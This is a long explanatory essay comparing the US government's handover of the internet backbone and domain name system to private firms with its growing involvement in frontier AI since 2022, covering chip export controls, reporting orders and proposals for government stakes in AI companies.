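# State involvement in the internet and in frontier AI: opposite paths, and who ends up in control

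## What is being compared, and what it means to control a technology

In the United States, the internet moved from government to private companies, while frontier artificial intelligence (AI) began with private companies and has been moving towards government. US government agencies paid for ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet, and by 1995 they had handed the long-distance part of the system to commercial operators. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them, came out of private firms such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The US government did not intervene forcefully until 2022, when it began to restrict exports of the chips that such models need.

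People who compare AI with the internet want to know who will control AI, and they suspect that the internet's history offers a precedent or a warning. They disagree partly because they use "government technology" and "control" to mean different things.

### Who has made the comparison

The idea that the state usually comes first has scholarly support. The economist Vernon Ruttan traced five broad technologies (aircraft, nuclear power, computers and semiconductors, the internet, and the space industries) back to military research and procurement. AI looks like an exception to this pattern.

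Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said in a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, that AI is a revolutionary technology, "probably the first one since the railroad", that comes almost entirely from the private sector. With nuclear weapons and space, he said, private firms may have done the work, but the government paid. (The railroads were not a purely private effort either, since Congress gave the western lines large grants of public land.) Buchanan feared that American companies would invent advanced AI but that other countries' armed forces and spies would be quicker to exploit it, much as Germany worked out in the Second World War how to use the tank, which Britain and France had invented in the First. He also disclosed that he advises Anthropic and other AI companies.

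His former colleague Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had made the official version of the argument a year earlier. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) listed nuclear physics, space exploration, personal computing and the internet as fields in which the government took an early and critical role, and said that most of the recent AI revolution was different. He was partly pleased about this, since American firms led the world and taxpayers did not have to cover the full cost of training the models. But he conceded that the Department of Defense and other agencies had funded a large share of AI work in the 20th century, which limits the contrast to roughly the last decade of AI and leaves out most of the field's history.

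In 2018, Axios' *A power shift in AI funding may hobble the U.S* reported that private investors supplied the large majority of American AI funding. Google had just pulled out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, after protests by its employees, and two smaller firms had ruled out similar work. Will Carter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told Axios that private investors want results within about three years, which he thought was too short for meaningful advances in AI. He was wrong about that, as private money paid for most of the advances that followed. In 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent an estimated $420 billion on AI infrastructure, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*, a news agency's summary of a Congressional Research Service report.

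People who agree on the facts have drawn different lessons from them. Vivek Chilukuri, a commentator in *Noteworthy* (2024), the think tank CNAS's annotated edition of Biden's national security memorandum on AI, wanted Washington and the leading companies to govern the technology jointly. Chris Mattmann, who spent 24 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, told Haddad (2026), in *Funding the future*, that the country should use its national laboratories to build AI rather than remain merely a user of it. Klee Dienes, an engineer Haddad also interviewed, credits the internet's success to its public origins. He says government wanted open standards so that anyone could add to the network, and closed rivals such as America Online and the French Minitel lost. But the French state launched Minitel and gave many households a free terminal, so public backing alone cannot explain why the internet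 won.

### Five kinds of state involvement

Buchanan's remark concerns who paid for nuclear weapons, but a government can fund a technology and leave the work to others. It can also own the technology, operate it, restrict access to it, or buy it, and these five roles should be distinguished.

Funding means paying for development, often long before there is anything to sell. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran prize competitions for self-driving cars. A Stanford team won one in 2005, and Google later recruited that team to start its own car project. Public money helped start the self-driving car industry, but the public does not own or run it.

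Owning means holding the asset, or shares in the company that holds it. Intel's managers still run the chipmaker, even though the US government owns part of it. Under a 2025 agreement, the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the company and got no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Operating means running a service day to day. The US military operates the whole GPS satellite system but keeps almost nobody out, since anyone with a phone may use the civilian signal for free.

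A government can restrict access to a technology without funding or owning it. In 2022, the US government used export controls, rules that forbid sales to foreign buyers or require a license for them, to bar sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, although it owned neither the chips nor the companies that designed them.

Buying is the most ordinary of the five, but it can still shape a technology. The government was the dominant early customer for transistors and integrated circuits, and according to Haddad its orders drove manufacturers to make them cheaper and more reliable. But a buyer needs a willing seller, and the Pentagon lost one in Project Maven.

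The claim that the internet moved from government to companies is mostly about who funded and operated it. When people say AI is moving from companies towards government, they mostly mean that the state is restricting and buying it, though some state ownership is now under discussion. These are changes in different kinds of state involvement, so they need not be opposites, which is one reason to doubt the comparison.

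### Control as the power to decide

None of these five things is the same as control. Control is the power to decide what is built, who may use it and for what, and when it is released or stopped. One party may hold only some of these powers.

Companies have made most of the decisions about what to build in frontier AI. Chilukuri wrote in 2024 that private companies were making the overwhelming majority of decisions about investment, development and governance. He contrasted this with the Manhattan Project, in which a few government laboratories did the breakthrough research, and with ordinary defence contracting, in which the government is the final customer of a few large firms. AI companies sell mostly to other private companies, so they would survive losing the Pentagon as a client.

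The government and companies share decisions about who may use the technology, because export law lets the government shut out foreign customers. A company can decide what its AI may be used for, as Google did when it withdrew from Maven under pressure from its staff. The 2024 memorandum gave a government institute the job of testing frontier models before release, but the testing was voluntary. The agreement that leading AI companies signed at the end of September 2026, covering internal controls and outside audits, is also voluntary. The government therefore currently has firm legal control over part of one decision and considerable influence over the rest.

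Ownership and control tend to go together because shares normally carry votes, but a contract can separate them in either direction. The Intel deal gave the government shares but no board seat. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel acquired US Steel, the government demanded a "golden share" as a condition of approval, which gives it special governance rights even though Nippon Steel owns the company.

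Proposals for AI companies vary in the same way. The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a bill described by IANS, would require certain AI companies to give half their equity to a public fund, and would give the government votes and board representation. By contrast, in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, S. Yash Kalash of the Centre for International Governance Innovation recommends small stakes with limited voting rights, held in a walled-off fund so that politicians cannot steer the AI systems. OpenAI has reportedly discussed offering the government a 5% stake. Without special rights, a stake of that size could make the public somewhat richer without changing who makes the company's decisions.

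### Chips and weights

How far a government can control a technology also depends on the technology's physical components. *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes frontier models as increasingly large and capable systems that need orders of magnitude more computing resources than earlier kinds of AI. These resources, called compute, are the specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Developers use compute to train a model, which means adjusting it using vast amounts of data until it performs well, and then to run it for users.

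Chips are physical goods with an extremely complicated supply chain, which gives a government places to intervene. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he and a small group of colleagues arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power was central, and that they put the chip controls in place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking first, and very powerful AI after that. The state's first big move on frontier AI was a hardware rule, and the officials behind it did not need anyone to agree with them about where AI was heading.

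Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights, which is much harder to control. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can turn away a customer, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. If it lets anyone download them, making the model "open-weight", it permanently gives up those powers because it cannot recall the copies. Paul Scharre, another of the CNAS commentators, thought in 2024 that open releases were one reason Chinese developers were not far behind the best American laboratories.

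### Securitisation and nationalization

Forecasts about the state and AI often refer to securitisation, the shift of decisions about a technology from civilian and commercial hands to national-security bodies. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, treats it as a spectrum, with the Manhattan Project and aircraft carriers at one end, energy production in the middle, and computers and the internet at the mostly civilian end. The internet began as a military project, so a technology can evidently move along the spectrum, although Leicht thinks securitisation is very hard to undo once secrecy and defence contracts are in place.

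Hard nationalization means that a government takes ownership of a company or its assets. The bill for a compulsory 50% stake comes close to that, and the Congressional Research Service expects that companies or shareholders could challenge it in court. Soft nationalization means that a government gains increasing control over companies that stay in private hands, through contracts, security rules, export law, stakes and pressure. Kalash argues that "nationalization" of roughly this kind is already emerging in the United States, India, Europe, the Gulf and China. However, he includes subsidies and passive stakes, which may give a government very little control. They count as soft nationalization only if they give the government a say in what the company does.

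### Four views, and the difference between a forecast and a wish

There are four main views of who will control AI:

- The government will take control, because the models will matter too much to national security for any state to leave them in private hands.
- The companies will keep control, because they own the models, employ the people who understand them and pay the bills.
- State and companies will merge their power, until it makes little sense to ask which of them is in charge.
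- Control will loosen and spread, because copied weights and rival developers will leave nobody with a firm grip.

The same event can support more than one of these. In October 2026 President Trump announced that taxpayers would receive a 40% stake in a new Maryland shipyard belonging to Anduril, a defence startup. Herbst (2026), in *The Charter*, looked for the terms and found none, so he could not tell whether the stake brought any say over the yard. He observed that the announcement fits equally well with the state taking over a private firm and with the two becoming one. Government activity is also a poor guide to who is in control because a state can be very active on the companies' behalf. The AI Now Institute, in *The AGI Mythology*, describes the US government under both Biden and Trump as the "chief enabler" of American AI firms.

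All four views are predictions, whereas much of the writing on the subject offers recommendations. The two are easy to confuse because they share a vocabulary. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for the government to nationalize the AI companies, and a reader could agree with that and still expect it never to happen. Bruce Schneier, in *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, wants a publicly funded model, and points out that a government could build one without owning the whole supply chain. Buchanan, in GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?*, hopes that AI will not concentrate too much power in either corporations or the state, though three of the four views give him little reason to expect that.

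Opinions from inside the government are harder to sort, because officials may get to act on them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said "I hope not" when asked in September 2026 whether Washington should take stakes in the big AI companies, according to BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. When TIME asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might".

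Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Writing in early 2025, Leicht complained that the widely read essay *Situational Awareness* had treated the nationalization of advanced AI as inevitable, and that many of the people who repeated such forecasts stood to gain from them: AI developers could use security work to shut out newer competitors, and safety advocates could get a hearing from Republicans who would never regulate a consumer product. Everyone else would then prepare for a security takeover, which would make it more likely. Some of his evidence that no such shift was under way is now out of date, since the Intel stake and the talk of stakes in AI companies came later. His point about motives holds up better, and it applies equally to a company that forecasts its own independence.

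## How the US government built the internet's backbone and handed it to companies

In 1995, the US government gave up the internet's backbone, the long-distance, high-capacity network through which smaller networks reached one another. It had very little to sell, because private contractors already ran the backbone on their own lines and machines. The government's role was to pay part of the bill and decide what traffic the network could carry. Privatization meant that it stopped paying and stopped setting those rules.

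### ARPANET and NSFNET

The Pentagon's ARPA, now DARPA, started the ARPANET computer network in 1969 so that its contractors could work together even though they owned different makes of computer. Only people on official government business could use it, which left out most universities. In 1979 the country had 120 university computer science departments, but only 15 of ARPANET's 61 sites were at those universities, according to Kesan and Shah's *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us*, a 2001 law review article on the internet's privatization.

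ARPANET's most lasting product was TCP/IP, a set of rules that lets different kinds of networks pass data to one another. Robert Kahn of ARPA and Vinton Cerf of Stanford designed it around 1973. ARPA made it compulsory on ARPANET on 1 January 1983, about a year before the military moved its own sites to a separate network. According to Kahn's *The Role of Government in the Evolution of the Internet* (1994), ARPA not only funded research in these years but also leased and bought the components, hired contractors to run the system from day to day, and set overall policy.

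According to Cerf, ARPA paid directly for ARPANET, the National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for its successor, and NASA and the Department of Energy each paid for their own networks. He was correcting Fidelman (2026), who had written in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, part of a mailing-list discussion among internet veterans, that the early networks had paid for themselves out of revenue.

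That successor was NSFNET. NSF, the agency that funds most American academic science outside medicine, wanted researchers everywhere to have access to its new supercomputer centres, and in 1985 it hired Dennis Jennings to build a network for them. Jennings decided that the network should serve all kinds of academic work, not just supercomputing. He arranged it in three layers, with a national backbone connecting regional networks, which connected campuses. He also chose TCP/IP, which Kesan and Shah describe as the only protocol available that no company owned. If he had picked a computer maker's own protocol, that company would have had power over everything built later.

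The first NSFNET ran at 56 kilobits per second and soon became congested. In 1987 NSF invited bids to rebuild it. It rejected three of the six bids as technically inadequate and chose the cheapest of the rest, at $14 million, over bids of $25 million and $40 million. The winners were Merit, a computer network run by Michigan's universities, together with IBM and the long-distance telephone company MCI. They could bid low because IBM offered $10 million in equipment and services, the state of Michigan offered $5 million, and MCI cut the price of its lines by about $5 million. These planned contributions exceeded NSF's. According to *Internet Ascendant, Part 2*, a narrative history of the period, MCI contributed because it had laid fibre-optic cable with far more capacity than telephone calls could fill and wanted to learn the data business.

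The new backbone opened in July 1988 at 1.5 megabits per second, and the partners had upgraded it to 45 megabits by the end of 1991. A single mobile phone connection can now be faster than that. *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (Harris and Gerich, 1996), an account by two Merit employees, reports that the backbone was the fastest research network in the world at the time and that its traffic doubled every seven months. ARPA switched off the last part of the obsolete ARPANET in 1990.

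NSF spent more than $200 million on the NSFNET programme. Kesan and Shah add that other public bodies, including state governments and state universities, probably spent more than $2 billion on networking connected with it. Westnet, a regional network, estimated that each federal dollar drew in $31 of state and local money. These rough figures suggest that most of the public money came from outside the federal government, and the states and universities that spent it had no formal say in what NSF did with the backbone.

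### The ban on commercial traffic

NSF's job was to support research and education, so it restricted its backbone to those purposes. Under its acceptable use policy, whether a message was allowed depended on its purpose, not its sender. Lexis, a commercial legal database, could use the backbone to serve law students, because that supported education, but not to serve Apple's legal department.

NSF had no practical way to enforce this. Merit asked the regional networks to sign a statement agreeing to the policy, and after that compliance depended on users' honesty. Email was private, so people could use it for business without much risk. Stephen Wolff, who ran NSF's networking division from 1986, also read the policy generously. In 1988 he let MCI's commercial email service connect as an experiment, on the grounds that researchers would benefit from being able to email more people. *Internet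 Ascendant, Part 2* calls this a stretch, and it probably was, but Wolff wanted commercial traffic because he thought it would attract the private investment that would eventually replace NSF's.

Companies with lawyers were more cautious than individual users. Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, told a congressional hearing that publishers and database firms were staying away because nobody could tell them exactly what the policy allowed. At the same hearing, Eric Hood, who spoke for the regional networks, compared the policy to having two telephones on every desk, one for educational calls and one for commercial (*Management of NSF Network*, Habermann, Hood and colleagues, 1992).

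The ban therefore created a market for networks that didn't impose it. Kesan and Shah say that NSF understood this and expected commercial backbones to result. NSF had also been telling the regional networks to find paying customers, because it planned to withdraw their subsidies. Some of the people running those networks started their own companies. Performance Systems International (PSI) came out of the New York regional network, and UUNET came out of a seismic research centre funded by the Pentagon.

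These companies still needed a way to reach one another's customers without crossing the government's backbone. The heads of PSI, UUNET and CERFnet, a San Diego network, met one evening at the home of PSI's William Schrader to work out how, as Susan Estrada of CERFnet recalled in a webinar held by the university networking consortium Internet2 (2021). They set up the Commercial Internet Exchange, or CIX, announced it in March 1991 and switched it on that July. Members accepted any kind of traffic from one another and did not charge by volume. By March 1992 a customer of any member could reach more than 3,000 companies this way. The commercial internet began partly as a way around a government rule, and many of the people who built it had learned the work on government-funded networks.

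### The ANS affair

The companies that ran NSFNET wanted commercial customers too. In June 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI told Wolff that they were forming a nonprofit company, Advanced Network Services (ANS), to operate the backbone as Merit's subcontractor. They argued that the upgrade to 45 megabits needed private investment and that investors would want to sell some of the capacity.

In a letter dated 10 September 1990, Wolff agreed to let the new company, ANS, connect commercial users to the NSFNET backbone. He set conditions, including that those users pay at least the full average cost of their connection. The partners announced ANS publicly a week later, but neither they nor NSF mentioned the permission.

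ANS then divided the backbone into two networks on paper. NSFNET carried research traffic under the acceptable use policy, and ANSnet carried whatever ANS allowed, over the same lines and machines. In May 1991 ANS created a for-profit subsidiary, ANS CO+RE, to sell commercial access, and signed its first commercial customer that September. No other company had permission to sell such access. A competitor asked NSF for the paperwork, and NSF released the agreement about a year after making it.

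ANS's rivals complained that a publicly subsidised contractor was using the public's network to compete with them. Gordon Cook, an independent reporter, used ANS's tax filings to check its claim that it was putting twice as much into the backbone as NSF. He found that on the most generous reading it had put in 4% more than NSF, and on a stricter reading it was making a profit from the government. Rivals also complained that ANS would not join CIX on the standard terms and instead offered to exchange traffic for a fee based on volume. Kesan and Shah concede that this was rational, since ANS would have lost its monopoly as soon as it connected freely, and they blame NSF for letting its contractor get into that position.

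At a congressional hearing on 12 March 1992, Schrader said that NSF had privately given ANS exclusive commercial use of the network, which he likened to "giving a federal park to K-mart" (Schrader 1992, *Hearing on the Management and Operation of the NSFNet*). Kapor said that NSF had made important decisions without asking the public or the commercial providers. Both men had an interest in the outcome, as Schrader ran PSI and Kapor chaired CIX. Michael Roberts, who spoke for 48 universities, sided with NSF, saying in his written testimony that no federal agency had a duty to guarantee private firms a place in a market.

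NSF's Inspector General then investigated, and reported in March 1993. The investigators found so few records that they had to reconstruct Wolff's reasoning from interviews two years later. They also found no sign that anyone at NSF had reviewed his decision, which they said reduced their confidence in it. But they found nothing wrong with commercializing the network, which they thought fitted NSF's policy of connecting more people for the benefit of researchers. On this evidence NSF was careless, though nobody showed that it was corrupt.

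By then the pressure had worked. ANS connected to CIX on a trial basis in June 1992 and joined formally in February 1994. Kesan and Shah say that ANS held back competition for almost four years, although traffic was already flowing between CIX and ANS's commercial customers for the last year and a half. In late 1992 Congress also loosened the rule that had given ANS its advantage. An amendment by Representative Rick Boucher allowed NSF's networks to carry traffic other than research and education if this tended to make them more useful for those purposes. Almost any paying customer could meet that test by bringing in money for expansion.

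Merit's own explanation of ANS has changed. In 1996 Harris and Gerich wrote that the partners had created it to cope with an increasingly complex network. At the 2021 webinar, Elise Gerich called it a step towards privatization.

### Replacing one backbone with several

The government had long intended to give up the network but had never decided how. A 1989 White House plan promised "a specific, structured process" for turning it into a commercial service but made no agency responsible for that process. Congress left the question to the users, the companies and the agencies. In practice the decision fell to NSF, and largely to Wolff's division within it.

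NSF collected ideas at workshops. About 30 people attended the first, an invitation-only meeting at Harvard in March 1990. The second was open to anyone who could pay a fee of roughly $750 to $1,500. The process became more public after the dispute over ANS. NSF published a draft plan in June 1992, received more than 240 pages of comments, and issued its final request for bids in May 1993.

The plan replaced the single backbone with several national ones, each run by a different company. Each regional network would choose one of these companies as its supplier, and NSF would help pay for this with a subsidy that shrank to nothing over four years. NSF also ordered a separate high-speed network for researchers, which MCI built, and gave Merit and the University of Southern California the job of tracking the routes between all the networks.

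The competing backbones needed somewhere to meet, or customers of one would have been unable to reach customers of another. NSF's answer was the network access point, a site with shared switching equipment to which each company ran a line and where it could hand over data meant for other companies' customers. CIX and two exchanges for federal agencies already worked in this way. In February 1994 NSF announced who would run the four access points:

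| Access point | Operator |
|---|---|
| New York (the site was in Pennsauken, New Jersey) | Sprint |
| Washington, D.C. | MFS |
| Chicago | Ameritech |
| California | Pacific Bell |

All four were telecommunications companies, and Sprint was also one of the largest backbone providers. NSF had thus given control of one of the meeting places to a company that competed with others using it.

All the regional networks missed the 31 October 1994 deadline to leave NSFNET, one by a day and others by three or four months. Merit announced that it would cut the remaining connections on Friday 21 April 1995, nine days before the backbone was due to close, to find out who would lose service. Several networks protested that they would drop off the internet altogether, and Merit made special arrangements for them. The backbone closed at midnight on 30 April with little trouble. In August 1996 NSF announced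 that it would also stop sponsoring the access points, which ended its involvement in the commercial internet's backbone.

Very few people outside the industry took part in these decisions. Kesan and Shah found almost no public debate and no organised opposition. Both parties favoured deregulation, and as early as 1989 Senator Al Gore proposed in a bill that the government phase out its network once commercial ones could replace it. The nearest thing to dissent was Senator Daniel Inouye's proposal to reserve a share of network capacity for noncommercial use, which failed. The only public-interest group to comment on NSF's plans was the Electronic Frontier Foundation, whose president, Kapor, also chaired the commercial providers' trade association.

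Politicians disagreed about who should pay for the next stage. Gore had wanted the government to fund a new national network for its first five years, but on 21 December 1992, shortly before he became vice president, he said private companies would pay for most of it. The Democratic National Committee received $90,000 from four telephone companies that same day. Kesan and Shah report both facts without claiming that one caused the other. The donations cannot explain the decision to privatize, which was several years old by then. They might have influenced Gore's change of mind about funding, but the timing alone does not prove it.

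### No interconnection rule

NSF expected the big backbone companies to connect to the access points but did not require them to exchange traffic fairly with the other companies there. Kesan and Shah criticise this omission more than any other. Telephone regulators had long made rival companies carry one another's calls. In 1991 Kapor had suggested ways of doing something similar for the internet, none of which happened: NSF could write the duty into its contracts, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could impose it, or the companies could sign a binding agreement among themselves.

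The case for a rule requiring networks to connect rests on network effects. A network is worth more to each customer when it reaches more people. Suppose one telephone company has 90% of a city's customers and another has 10%. If the two connect, a newcomer can call everyone from either network, but if they do not, nearly every newcomer will choose the larger one. The larger company therefore gains by refusing to connect or by charging a lot for it, and the smaller company may not survive a refusal.

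Kesan and Shah argue that the backbone market went this way. NSF also set no performance standards for the access points, although NASA had asked for them, and the access points soon became congested. Sprint's own backbone ran at 2.5 gigabits per second, while the fastest connection at the access point it managed ran at 45 megabits per second, less than a fiftieth as fast. The company InterNAP estimated that the public access points lost between 10% and 40% of the data packets passing through them, forcing computers to resend them. InterNAP sold ways of avoiding the access points, so its estimate is probably on the high side.

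The largest companies avoided the congestion by connecting to one another privately and for free, an arrangement known as peering. In 1997 UUNET said it would no longer peer with networks much smaller than itself, and smaller networks had to start paying. They often had to keep the terms secret, which made it hard to tell whether the price was fair. By 2000 UUNET was charging about twice as much as smaller backbones.

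According to Kesan and Shah, writing in 2001, the handover left five companies in control of 80% of the backbone: MCI WorldCom, Genuity, AT&T, Sprint and Cable & Wireless. They took the figure from a *Forbes* article published the year before. They noted that there had also been five major backbones in 1995, and that most of the new five had inherited their networks from the old ones. AT&T was an exception, but it had entered the market partly by buying other companies' networks.

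The economist Shane Greenstein, who wrote a history of how the internet became commercial, judges NSF more kindly, concluding that it "got it right, but they also got quite lucky". Kesan and Shah quote this in a footnote and reply that he was studying a different market, the small firms that sold internet access to the public. Their objection is fair as it applies to the backbone, but Greenstein's market arguably mattered more to the public, because most households dealt with one of these thousands of small firms and never with a backbone company.

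Wolff's reasons for ending NSF's support had little to do with market structure. In Merit's final report on the project, reproduced in Living Internet's *The NSFNET Backbone Project, 1987*, he said that NSF has limited money and must stop doing old things to start new ones. Once anyone could buy a service as an ordinary product, he saw "no reason for NSF to be supporting it". He admitted that some people got hurt in the process. He had also considered the danger that the telephone companies would take over. "Be careful when you begin to dance with the elephants," he told Cook in 1994, but he added that the country had laws against anticompetitive behaviour.

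The government had given up its power to set terms in advance, but it could still use antitrust law to block mergers. When WorldCom, which already owned UUNET, bought MCI in 1998, American and European regulators made MCI sell its internet business first. In 2000 they opposed WorldCom's attempt to buy Sprint, and the deal collapsed.

The five companies did not dominate for long. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 after an accounting fraud, and Genuity went bankrupt the same year. Kesan and Shah had used Level 3 as their example of a newcomer shut out by the incumbents, and had joked that the only way to become a large backbone provider was to buy one. Level 3 then bought Genuity's network at a bankruptcy price and became one of the largest backbones in the world.

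*Happy Birthday, Backbone* (Kende, 2015) looked back at the market 20 years after the shutdown. Michael Kende had reviewed the backbone mergers at the FCC and had argued in 2000 that competition made an interconnection rule unnecessary, a claim for which Kesan and Shah said he gave no evidence. By 2015, he wrote, Sprint was the only one of the largest backbones of 1995 that survived in its original form. There were hundreds of exchange points around the world, some owned by the networks that used them, and a new kind of company was storing popular content close to users so that less of it had to cross a backbone. Prices fell from UUNET's rate of $875 per megabit in 2000 to a dollar or two for large buyers in American cities by the mid-2010s.

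The fall in prices is evidence against the fear that five companies would keep the backbone for good, but it does not prove that NSF was right to impose no rule, because better fibre and equipment would have cut prices under almost any market structure. Kesan and Shah's account of how the big companies treated smaller ones still stands, as does their complaint that NSF gave up its best chance to prevent it. In 1993 the companies wanted NSF's contracts and would probably have accepted conditions, but a few years later the FCC's chairman could not get the largest providers to meet to discuss the subject.

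### Domain names

The government kept control of the internet's names for much longer than it kept the backbone. The domain name system translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. In 1993 an NSF agreement put Network Solutions, a small Virginia company, in charge of registering names in the most popular categories, including .com. Registration was free at first because NSF paid for it. In 1995 NSF let the company charge $50 a year per name while keeping it as the only registrar for .com.

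Kesan and Shah see this as a repeat of the ANS mistake, because the government had given a contractor exclusive control of something that was about to become valuable. A buyer paid $3.9 million for Network Solutions in 1995, and within five years the company's market value reached $21 billion. Much of that was stock market mania, but investors were also paying for a monopoly that a public agency had given the company without its having to outbid anyone.

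In 1998 the Clinton administration chose a new California nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), to coordinate the domain name system. From 1999 ICANN allowed other companies to sell .com names to the public, and prices fell. Network Solutions kept the master list of .com names and charged every seller a fee. Verisign acquired that business in 2000. Kesan and Shah wrote in 2001 that there was still no competition in domain names. This overstated the problem in retail sales but was correct about the master list.

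ICANN worked under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which had to approve every change to the root zone, the top-level list that tells computers where to find .com, .org or a country's own domain. Other governments disliked this arrangement, especially after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. In March 2014 the department said it would give up the role, provided no government or intergovernmental body took its place. This time there was a public argument. Senator Ted Cruz campaigned against the plan, and four states sued to stop it. Both efforts failed, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016, more than 21 years after NSF had closed its backbone.

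Even then, the Commerce Department kept a separate agreement with Verisign that limits how much the company can charge for .com names. NSF never placed a condition of this kind on the backbone.

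## How the US government moved into frontier AI after 2022

When NSF handed over the internet's backbone, it gave up its rules on commercial traffic and put almost nothing in their place. With frontier AI, the US government has been adding rules to an industry that private investors built. It began by restricting chip sales to foreign buyers, above all Chinese ones, and those restrictions are mostly still in place. Its rules for American developers have been much less stable. Biden made companies report their largest training runs, Trump abolished that requirement, and the White House now relies mainly on the companies' promises.

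These are the main federal measures as of early December 2026:

| Measure | What it required, and of whom | Legal basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, October 2022, tightened in 2023 and 2024 | Sellers need a licence to send advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | In force, with amendments |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Developers had to report large training runs and computing clusters | Defense Production Act | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
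| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Federal agencies had to adopt and test AI; companies had no duties | The president's authority over agencies | Trump's revocation of the 2023 order did not name it |
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Sellers would have needed licences worldwide for advanced chips and some model weights | Export Control Reform Act | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
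| H200 rule, January 2026 | Sellers may apply to send China some advanced chips, on conditions | Export Control Reform Act | In force |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Developers may give the government up to 30 days' early access | The president's authority over agencies | In force, voluntary for companies |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies promised four layers of controls | None | Voluntary; first deadline 31 December 2026 |
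| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Sellers need a licence to supply foreign data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | Export Control Reform Act | In force since 19 November |

### Chip export controls, 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, issued the first chip rule on 7 October 2022, 54 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. BIS put the rule into effect before asking for comments, so the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), which represents American chipmakers, sent in its comments three months after the rule was issued. The 2018 Act allows this because it exempts export rules from the usual duty to consult the public in advance (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). NSF, by contrast, had asked for comments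 on its backbone plan before it invited bids.

The rule covered much more than chip sales, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), a legal summary. A seller needed a licence to send China advanced chips or the machines for making them, and sometimes needed one for less advanced goods if they were going into a Chinese supercomputer or an advanced chip factory. The rule also applied to some goods made abroad. Under a "foreign direct product rule", a chip made in Taiwan with American technology can need an American licence even if it never enters the United States. An American engineer could also need a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even when no American product was involved.

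Companies soon found ways around the 2022 rule. It covered only chips that were both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and began to measure performance density, roughly a chip's processing power divided by its area. It also extended the licensing requirement to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers had been getting chips through intermediaries, and added 13 organisations to its trade blacklist, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip, through the *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

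The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave a military reason for the 2023 changes, which was to keep China from getting technology to modernise its armed forces. The lawyers who summarised the rule for Mondaq thought its main concern was to preserve the American lead in AI. The two aims are hard to separate, since a weapons laboratory and a chatbot company can use the same chips. But the second aim is much broader and would justify restricting almost any large purchase of AI chips by a Chinese company.

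### Compulsory reports, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order imposed reporting duties on American AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence.

Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports. A company training a large enough model, or planning to, had to disclose the training run, who held the model's weights and how it protected them. It also had to share its safety test results, including whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain or could find and exploit software flaws. Anyone with a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

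The provisional thresholds were 10²⁶ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a reportable cluster needed roughly 100,000 of them. Such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed, or about a month at the perhaps 40% of theoretical speed that real training runs reach. By most outside estimates, nobody had yet trained a model that large, so in practice the reporting duty concerned the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the training threshold was a thousand times lower.

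These provisions gave the government information but no power to block a model's release. A developer that found its model could help someone make a biological weapon had to report the finding but could still release the model. In another part of the order, Biden used emergency economic powers to have the Commerce Department propose rules that would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

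In October 2024, Biden issued a national security memorandum instructing federal agencies to adopt frontier models for military and intelligence work, help protect AI developers from foreign spies, and treat the AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department, as the industry's main contact for testing. The memorandum put no duties on companies.

Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Commerce had proposed a permanent reporting rule by then but had not finished it. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 article in The Cairo Review, argues that the order nevertheless "normalized a crucial principle", that large models and clusters are national-security matters the state may inspect. But the principle can't have been very well established if a new president could drop it within 15 months and American developers could carry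 on as before.

### The diffusion rule

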